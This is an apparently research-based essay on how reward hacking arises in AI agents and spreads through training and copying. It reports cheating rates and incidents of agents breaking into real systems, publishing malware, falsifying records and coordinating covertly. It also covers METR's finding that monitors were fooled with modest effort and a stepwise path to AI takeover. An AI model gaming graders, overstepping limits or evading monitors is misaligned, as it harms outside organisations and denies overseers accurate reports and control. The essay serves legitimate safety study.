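*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) directly tested whether agents copy their teammates' cheating, in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

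Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see only its neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

These experiments make OpenAI's figures harder to interpret. An impossible task may have led an agent to the message board, but once there it saw hundreds of others cheating. At the height of the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90 per cent of the agents on the board had joined it. Task difficulty probably explains much of why agents reached the board, but they may have acted as they did afterwards more because they were copying others.

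### Differences between models

If some models overstep far more than others on the same tasks, the tasks cannot be the whole cause. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. The researchers told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program that none of the models had a realistic chance of beating honestly. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 per cent of its runs, while the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36 per cent. The experiment does not show how often either model would cheat in a game it could win.

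AISI's study of cheating compared five models on hacking tasks with explicit rules. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs, and Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 per cent. AISI treats these rates as minimums because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. The institute found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and concluded that how developers train a model has a substantial effect on how often it cheats.

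Mythos Preview cheated less than GPT-5.6 Sol in that study, but days later Mythos 5 did far worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the simulated networks. Mythos 5 is a different model, and the incident report counted only actions against real people and organisations, while the study also counted actions such as looking up a solution online. Still, a company that used one of these tests to choose the safest model could have picked from the family that did worse on the other.

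The security start-up Gray Swan launched the most recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and the report Cawley described, that the newest models cheat less, is based on its results. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

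| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The results are more credible because Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so developers cannot train models on them. It also funds its public tests itself, although it sells private ones to AI developers. But the sample is small. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between 4.1 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

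Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than exploiting gaps. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent may have been looking for the quickest way to reach its goal, or it may just have been careless.

The wide differences between models may partly reflect their abilities, not just their tendencies to cheat, because the same task can be easy for one model and nearly impossible for another. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have cheated more than the Gemini 4 models partly because it could do less of the work honestly. The chess experiment avoids this problem because neither model could win. Gray Swan could avoid it too by comparing models only on scenarios that all of them can complete honestly.

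Its scenarios are also invented. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 per cent and of misrepresenting success in about another 2 per cent. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the conversion as complete. A low rate in ordinary use does not show that agents overstep without being pushed, because even routine work includes small tasks that an agent cannot manage.

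### Which causes come apart

The evidence for copying is the clearest, because Vaid changed what agents saw and measured how they responded. The evidence that models differ is also good, because o3 and o1-preview behaved very differently when neither could win. OpenAI's experiments show that its product instructions and software work well in combination, at least on the models it tested.

The effects of task difficulty, running time and copying are still hard to separate. OpenAI's unsolved tasks kept agents working for longer, which gave them more opportunity to find the board and follow its example. In the British tests, the faulty prompt, open internet access and lack of prohibitions occurred together. The runs with a working prompt are evidence against the idea that agents overstep only when they have no honest way to complete the task, but too little is known about those runs to say how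 often agents seek out gaps unprompted.

Seeking out gaps and being pushed into them are probably better thought of as two ends of a scale. An agent may work through some difficulty before it looks for a way around a rule, and how much may vary between models. If so, an impossible task would push nearly every model towards the gap, while a tedious one would push only the models most prone to looking for a way around rules.

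### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could test this by giving agents either a solvable or an impossible version of a task, and either a clear prohibition or none. Assigning the four combinations at random would ensure that no model or budget ended up mostly in one group. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Why agents overstep | Solvable, no prohibition | Solvable, clear prohibition | Impossible, no prohibition | Impossible, clear prohibition |
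|---|---|---|---|---|
| They seek gaps regardless | Often | Often | Often | Often |
| They are stuck | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Nobody told them not to | Often | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| They are stuck and nobody told them not to | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Rarely |

If the last explanation is right, operators could prevent most overstepping by either checking that tasks are solvable or writing better instructions. If agents instead overstep whenever they are stuck, better instructions won't help much, and operators would have to find every impossible task in advance.

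The solvable and impossible versions of each task should be as alike as possible. A researcher could start with a task that the model usually solves when no gap is available, then make it impossible by removing one necessary file. That would also deal with tasks that are easy for one model and too hard for another. Each agent should work alone so that it can't copy others, and researchers should compare agents after the same amount of work, since those with solvable tasks will finish sooner.

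They also need a reliable way to tell when an agent has used a gap. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in tasks, so that software can automatically record when an agent takes one. The benchmark also tests whether instructions keep agents from taking shortcuts that the instructions don't mention. The four-way experiment could test this too, by planting two gaps and naming only one in the prohibition. Both gaps should lead to dummy systems inside a sealed environment, so that no outsider gets hurt.

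The experiment would need far more runs than the British institute had. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 5 per cent rate of overstepping from a 10 per cent rate, researchers would need about 430 runs in each group, or roughly 1,700 for each model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July, so a large developer could easily run an experiment of this size.

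## Whether gaps left open in training make agents more exploitative

That experiment would measure how readily a finished model looks for gaps, but not explain where the habit came from. One likely source is the model's training. Developers train agents on enormous numbers of tasks, some of which contain gaps. If an agent earns a high score by using one, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to try something similar.

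OpenAI believes this happened to the research model behind most of the July break-in. If so, a gap can do harm long after it is closed, because the model keeps what it learned while the gap was open.

### How a lucky find becomes a habit

Suppose a developer uses the complaints report as a training task. The agent attempts it thousands of times, and an automated grader scores each attempt only on whether the report is accurate. The developer has forgotten to connect the database, so nearly every attempt fails. In one attempt, the agent looks around, finds the password in the shared folder and writes an accurate report, which the grader gives full marks. Training then makes everything the model did in that attempt more likely, including looking around.

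*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, contains a formula for the strength of this effect. The mathematics applies to any behaviour that a model sometimes shows. Let p be the share of attempts that include the behaviour, a the chance of a reward with it, b the chance of a reward without it, and R the overall chance of a reward. Among rewarded attempts, the share that include the behaviour is higher than p by

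p(1 − p)(a − b) / R

The difference is zero if the agent never tries the behaviour, or if the behaviour doesn't affect its score. It is negative if the behaviour lowers the score. The table applies the formula to an agent that searches for a way round the rules in 1 per cent of its attempts, with invented chances of success:

| Training task | Chance of a reward without searching | Chance of a reward with searching | Share of rewarded attempts that include searching |
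|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, gap open | 60% | 90% | 1.5% |
| Solvable, gap closed | 60% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Impossible, gap open | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Impossible, gap closed | 0% | 0% | No attempt earns a reward |

The impossible task with an open gap is by far the worst, because only searching for the gap earns a reward. The shift on the solvable task looks tiny, but it compounds. If each round of training reproduced the mix of rewarded attempts, the odds of searching would grow by half every round, and after 12 rounds the agent would search in 57 per cent of its attempts. Real training uses many more steps, each much smaller.

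How the training affects other tasks depends on what exactly the model learned from this one. It may have learned that the password is in the shared folder, which is useless elsewhere, or that it should look for another way in when a tool is missing, which is useful on almost any task. Both lessons earn the same reward on the complaints report, so the developer can't tell from the score which one the model learned.

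### What OpenAI found in its training records

After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final answers from millions of attempts in past training and test runs. It found that cheating had risen over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in the saved history of a software project. Such searches are awkward to forbid because developers often want agents to find existing shortcuts.

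The review also found that agents increasingly probed the computer systems around them for things they were not supposed to use over the part of the run that OpenAI examined. This probing was especially common when the tools or internet access that agents expected were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. So its training probably included many tasks of the worst kind in the table.

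The agent that changed a time stamp had a task like this, since the site it was using offered no way to set the time. It earned a reward for using its browser's excessive permissions. Cheating also earned a reward on a task that gave the agent a legitimate way to work. The agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original could send inputs to the original and compare the results with its own. Instead, it used a weakness in this arrangement to reach the original and copied it into its answer. The reward reinforced this behavior.

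The findings on communication are more mixed. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat during the run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents weren't meant to have, rose sharply. The flat overall rate suggests that training didn't just make the model more talkative. The pattern would make sense if training reinforced the messages that helped agents score, since messages that nobody answers get no reward.

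According to OpenAI, agents in training improvised their own channels in rare cases, even when the company had not switched on its official collaboration tool. If the company is right that this grew out of training agents in teamwork, some of the behaviour began as a skill OpenAI taught on purpose, and agents used the gap to apply it in a new setting.

### Other explanations for the rise

OpenAI's review is weaker evidence than it may look. The company had used hindsight to improve its methods for spotting the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A more sensitive search finds more cases at every stage of training, so it would not by itself produce an upward trend. But if OpenAI tuned the search to how the finished model reasoned, the search might detect misbehaviour more easily in later versions of the model than in earlier ones. The detailed results on probing and communication also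 come from one run, and the probing result covers only part of that run.

A bigger problem is that the agents' surroundings were changing along with the model. OpenAI trained the main July model while agents were using the package service as a message board. An agent training in June could find notes, and instructions for reaching the internet, that had not existed in April. Serious communication could therefore have risen even if the model's inclinations had stayed the same. The model was also becoming more capable, so a probe that would have failed early in training might have succeeded later.

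Outside investigators have not established whether gaps left open in training make agents more exploitative. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope of its investigation, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents and ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

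METR noticed one odd behavior that may have come from training. Many agents planned to falsify the record of their actions to fool the scorer, but they didn't seem to plan any changes to the record of their reasoning, where they discussed the scheme openly. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned that graders don't read them. METR isn't sure, and suggests that the agents could instead have got the idea from the paper describing the test.

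### Early and late versions of the same model

A fairer comparison would test early and late versions of a model in identical environments. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* with o3, an older OpenAI model. They compared versions OpenAI had saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's capabilities.

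The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know how far a model does what it believes its grader rewards. They call this reward-seeking, and it is more specific than cheating. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to help its users and a model that aims for high marks will behave identically as long as the grader rewards helping.

To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, meant to teach it that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers didn't put the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised this as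 a test and behaved accordingly.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Training made the model much more responsive to what it expected the grader to reward, rather than simply less honest. When the late version expected honesty to score well, it kept its promise more often than the early version did.

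The researchers found a similar trend with choices that have no moral significance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The model's preferences changed little when the grader was not one of the parties, which makes it less likely that later versions were just more easily swayed by documents of any kind. The method also gave the right answer on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular party.

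Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, after training that taught it to cheat. Beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating model's by 86. So learning to exploit weak tests may also make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about its grader in general.

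Some evidence also comes from models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between training environments that were easier to cheat in and those that were harder. The difference grew as training went on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity that represented the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The model had apparently learned to tell where the gaps were likely to be, whether or not it mentioned them in its reasoning.

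The o3 results have limits. The saved versions had received no safety training, so they were not the model customers used, and the tests covered mostly coding. The researchers also planted the beliefs, whereas a model in ordinary training has to work out what its grader rewards and may get it wrong.

The effect may not appear in every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate. One small replication, done during a training course, doesn't overturn the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently and Olmo's training may have rewarded studying the grader less. But it is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

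### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

None of these comparisons shows what would have happened if the gaps had been closed during training. An Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), comes closer. The researchers began with a model that had been trained on text but not yet with reinforcement learning. They taught it some ways to cheat at programming, either through invented documents or in its prompt. Then they trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training of Claude, choosing tasks they knew were open to cheating.

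The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide its real aims behind a well-behaved answer. It was also willing to cooperate with people who had malicious plans.

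Preventing the model from cheating in training prevented this spread to other tasks. That is the strongest evidence that exploiting gaps in training causes the spread, because it comes from an experimental intervention.

Another remedy that worked, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This suggests that the harm spreads less through the act of cheating than through what the model takes cheating to mean, because a model that has permission to cheat is not learning to defy anyone.

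Inoculation is less useful against the kind of exploitation seen in July. A model that has learned to use every gap it finds is hard to contain even if it isn't trying to sabotage anything. Højmark and colleagues also cite later work in which models trained with inoculation still picked up unwanted behaviour.

The main objection to the Anthropic study is that it gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and then selected tasks where that knowledge would help. This raised p in the earlier formula, the share of attempts that include the behaviour, from a very low starting point. Without that help, a model might take far longer to find the same tricks, or might never find them. This objection has become weaker as models have improved. The OpenAI agent that reached the hidden software and the agent that used its browser's permissions each found the weakness on their own.

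### Why varied training may make the habit more general

Most gaps are specific to one task, so it is not obvious why a model would learn a general lesson from them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for answering this kind of question. It describes, in measurable terms, the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Until now, people have mostly argued about these pressures informally.

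The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a much simpler model. In that model, reward-seeking could start out extremely rare and still dominate by the end if training was varied enough.

Training on many kinds of task can favour a general habit over a trick that works on only one. Suppose, for example, that each reward raises the odds of the rewarded behaviour by 1 per cent, and that training gives 1,000 rewards spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task can be rewarded at most 10 times, which would raise its odds by about 10 per cent. A habit that helps with every kind could be rewarded all 1,000 times, which would multiply its odds by about 21,000. If all 1,000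 rewards came from one kind of task, a trick that worked on it could be rewarded as often as the habit, and whichever was more common at the start would probably stay ahead.

The prediction is worrying because developers usually rely on varied tasks to teach a model what they meant and not some quirk of a single exercise. But working out what the grader rewards is useful on every exercise, so adding more exercises doesn't penalise it. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that a competent reward-seeker may score as well as a model that shares its developers' aims, in which case training has nothing to correct.

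Apollo Research has tested the framework on several training set-ups, but this prediction still needs a direct test on large models. The obvious test would be to train copies of a model with the same amount of computing power, give some copies more kinds of task than others, and compare how they behave when they find a gap in a task that none of them has seen. The failed replication on Olmo 3 makes this test more valuable, because the results might show what kind of training the effect depends on.

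### What a repair leaves behind

Closing a gap during training has a very different effect from closing it afterwards. In the invented example, the agent was searching for a way round the rules in 57 per cent of its attempts. If the developer closes the gap and keeps training the agent on the repaired task, searching becomes a waste of time. With the figures in the table, the odds of searching then halve every round, and after seven rounds the agent is back to searching in about 1 per cent of attempts. If the developer closes the gap after training has ended, the model doesn't change, so the agent will be as likely to search in its next job as before, and that job may have a different gap.

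Further training on repaired tasks may also teach a model to behave well only where it expects the same checks. A model that aims to satisfy its grader might learn only that this grader now checks for a stolen password. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that training meant to improve a model's behavior carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

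MacDiarmid and colleagues had a similar problem correcting their cheating model. Standard safety training, which mostly resembles ordinary conversation, made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better. So developers can remove some of what a model has learned from exploiting gaps, but they have to train it on the kind of work where they want it to behave well.

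The July agents' behavior fits this account but doesn't prove it. Those that set up a new message board after the repair may have learned the idea in training. But agents had invented the first board in the spring, so the July agents could also have come up with the idea on their own. Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the same tasks and the same repaired service to a version of the model saved before the first board existed.

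OpenAI acted as though the problem lay partly in the model. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main research model and the models derived from it. It also plans to check the behavior of models it uses only to teach other models. This is sensible, since a model that learns by imitating another could pick up the other's habits without encountering the gap that caused them.

A developer who finds a gap in a training task therefore needs to know how many attempts have already earned a reward through it. If only a few have, closing the gap and continuing training may be enough. If thousands have, it is safer to go back to a version of the model saved before the cheating earned rewards, and train it again on the repaired task.

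## What kinds of exploitation have been seen and what could follow

An agent that has learned to look for ways around its limits may find one in the wording of a test, in a forgotten password or in another agent that will help it. The location of the gap affects what the agent gains and what it could do next.

### Six kinds of gap

| Where the gap is | What the agent gains | A documented case | What failed |
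|---|---|---|---|
| Task and scoring rules | A high score without the intended work | An OpenAI agent copied a program that it was supposed to recreate without seeing | Automated grading |
| Permissions and exposed credentials | Access that its task does not require | An OpenAI agent changed a time stamp with its browser's administrator rights | Limits on permissions |
| Shared services | A way to reach other agents and leave things for them | OpenAI's agents used a package service as a message board | Isolation |
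| Human reviewers | A person's approval | An agent under test in Britain pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code | Monitoring (the volunteer refused) |
| Other agents | Extra labour and ideas | One agent assigned work to many others during the July incident | Training to distrust agents without authority |
| Slow or absent response | Time | A Claude agent broke into an outsider's system in January, and Anthropic found out in August | Checks on test records |

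Cheating on a score is the kind of exploitation that helps an agent least afterwards. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions, mentions more than 100 cheated solutions from METR's own tests. Such cheating misleads anyone who relies on the result, but it usually gives the agent nothing it could use on a different task.

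Administrator rights and time to work undisturbed are useful for almost any goal. The agents that took over OpenAI's package service were trying to pass a hacking test, but agents trying to stay hidden for a year would have needed much the same accounts.

Shared services are easy to overlook because their designers may never have meant to keep users apart. METR understands that this was true of OpenAI's package service, where agents could see traces of one another's downloads before any had tried to communicate.

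Agents that can communicate can assign each other tasks. METR picked 30 of the July runs at random and found that nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

The agent in the British test considered returning under a new identity after people challenged it, according to Scientific American. AISI called the episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. One volunteer's refusal is weak evidence that reviewers will usually resist, especially if agents can try thousands of them.

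The July break-in involved at least five of the six kinds of gap, and the agents had days to use them because nobody stopped them. A slow response makes every other gap more useful to an agent, which can do much more with a password it finds in a month than in an hour.

### The tests at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's agents had broken into real organisations months before the company knew. Anthropic began looking for such break-ins on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and reviewed 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents that the company had identified by 24 July, the earliest from April.

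In each incident, the agent's task was to break into a fictional organisation's network and find a hidden piece of data. Its instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and did not limit where it could look. However, the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. The fictional company it was targeting happened to share a name with a real website. In four runs, the agent had trouble reaching the fictional company and attacked the real one instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. The agent eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but this did not lead it to stop in any of them. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the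 exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. It thought it needed a phone number to open an account there, and it tried several ways of getting the money to pay for one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early on, the agent had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers around it showed the year as 2026.

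The third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January, in a set of runs that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records, including many from training, and found nothing else as serious.

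Meta had the same problem with the same testing partner. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake by the partner gave the model internet access (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Irregular told NPR (2026) that the incident was the same kind as Anthropic's and that the route to the internet had been easy to find.

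These incidents began as accidental failures. The agents were following their instructions in an environment that the instructions described as sealed. An incident is harder to call an accident once the agent realises that its target is real and carries on. An agent that explains away every sign that its target is real is about as dangerous to that target as one that doesn't care whether it is real.

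Anthropic's view of the incidents changed. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a critic who said the company later backed away from this view, and reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have handled the matter better. By September, Anthropic was most concerned about the recklessness of Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

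The July disclosure also shows that agents can do damage with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the attacks. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked them. It had switched those safeguards off for the tests, as evaluators usually do, and was relying on the test environment being sealed off, which nobody had checked.

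### Means, motive and opportunity

All of these agents were being tested. Agents that work inside AI companies could do more harm because they are close to the computers that train and run their successors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses that danger. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and explained how they used and monitored agents. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, which runs without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to remove.

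METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent is capable of, motive is whether it might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. An agent needs all three to do serious harm, so a company can be fairly safe if it is sure that its agents lack one of them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills that would matter most in a hidden deployment.

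Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish, or to look as though they had finished. But METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

To learn what opportunities a misbehaving model would have, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that this would be very hard for the models of the time, because they had to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult, whereas a person can plan an attack silently. METR believes the monitors would have caught its researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

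METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down, but it expected such robust deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

This was a judgement about what agents could have done, and it depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have left the exercise without the public finding out. The companies could also remove non-public details, and METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell whose safeguards were weakest.

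### The catalogue of 44 incidents

Much of the evidence about motive comes from METR's catalogue, which contains 44 incidents by METR's latest count. The catalogue excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's tests of models that companies shared with it, and participating companies contributed two more anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use.

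Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that describe their failures in detail will take up more of a list like this, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents behave worst.

METR grades each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Further up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. Seven of the incidents come from that model's own system card, which is a possible conflict of interest,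 but its ranking can't move an incident into a different tier.

Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if companies had applied it.

That is good news about the incidents in the catalogue, but an agent that had successfully erased the evidence probably wouldn't be in it. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. By July, some agents were already falsifying small parts of their own records.

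### From a hidden deployment to loss of control

Ajeya Cotra was much more worried after METR's July investigation than before it. Speaking for herself and not METR, she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

She was comparing how agents behaved, including how many cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they tried to conceal, not estimating a 50 per cent chance of a takeover. She thinks another jump of that size could motivate agents to work very hard to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company. She expects the most advanced agents to be capable of establishing one by about the end of February 2027, and considers it plausible that the rest of the path would follow.

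| Step | What it requires | What people have observed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents establish a lasting, hidden deployment inside an AI company | Computing power that nobody misses, and a reason to continue after the task ends | Agents created administrator accounts at OpenAI, but ran only as part of jobs that OpenAI had started |
| The deployment compromises the systems meant to find it | Access to security tools, and false records that people believe | Agents read credentials for a monitoring tool and falsified small parts of their own records |
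| It draws in newer and more capable models | Contact with those models, and influence over their loyalties | Agents recruited others running at the same time, and left a stolen key that a different model's agents used |
| The company hands more of its work to the compromised agents | Managers who trust the agents' work | Companies delegate a growing amount of research to agents, with no sign of a hidden group among them |
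| The agents control the company and the development of new models | Staff who can no longer check or reverse what agents do | Nothing of this kind |
| The agents seize power outside the company | Governments and armed forces that depend on the company's systems | Nothing of this kind |

The second step, when agents gain control of the systems that are supposed to reveal them, matters most. Until then, the company can switch off the computers it owns, as OpenAI eventually did. Afterwards, the staff may not know that there is anything to switch off, and they will keep supplying the deployment with computing power and better models.

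The notes that agents left on OpenAI's package service in the spring may already have influenced a later model, but those agents were looking for files and had no plan for their successors. Cotra's third step is much harder, because it requires agents to deliberately recruit newer models and keep them loyal to the group.

The fourth step depends largely on decisions that companies are making anyway. Mowshowitz relays the criticism, among others, that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Amodei regards this as ordinary business. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

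Cotra also doubts that people will get another warning as clear as the one in July. The agents made little effort to hide from humans because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. She thinks they could easily have been more careful if they had worried about human investigators.

### Reasons to expect less harm

The July agents were trying to pass a test, and an agent with that kind of goal has no obvious use for a hidden deployment that would keep running after the test. Anthropic likewise found no evidence in its first three incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own.

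Some agents in July risked their own scores to help the others, which is odd behaviour for a system that cares only about its own score. Agents willing to make sacrifices for a group are less selfish than people feared, but they would also make the group better at keeping a secret project going.

The agents worked together on an impressive scale, but often poorly. The agent that handed out much of the work complained of "too many duplicate efforts". The agents developed rules for managing one another, with signals such as HOLD and VETO, and reached some results that none could have reached alone. But hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make. Since they could not establish whether their main obstacle existed, agents like these would probably struggle to run a company in secret.

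The July agents also made little attempt to deceive people, since they falsified records mostly to fool the scorer. But people may read the same records, so a technique an agent develops to fool a grader could later mislead an investigator. The agent in the British test did deceive people, persistently and under several names, but it had little of the July agents' capacity for organisation. No known incident has combined that capacity with the manipulation of people on a large scale.

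The reassurance about goals is probably the weakest of these. A goal tied to a score is harmless in the long run only if the score arrives soon. If a company asks agents to manage a research project for six months and grades them at the end, the agents will have a reason throughout that time to protect their access, and perhaps to hide their shortcuts, even if they do not want power for its own sake.

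### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a detailed case that the risk from the company's own models is low. The case rests partly on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. The report also claims that the models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. If they did, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

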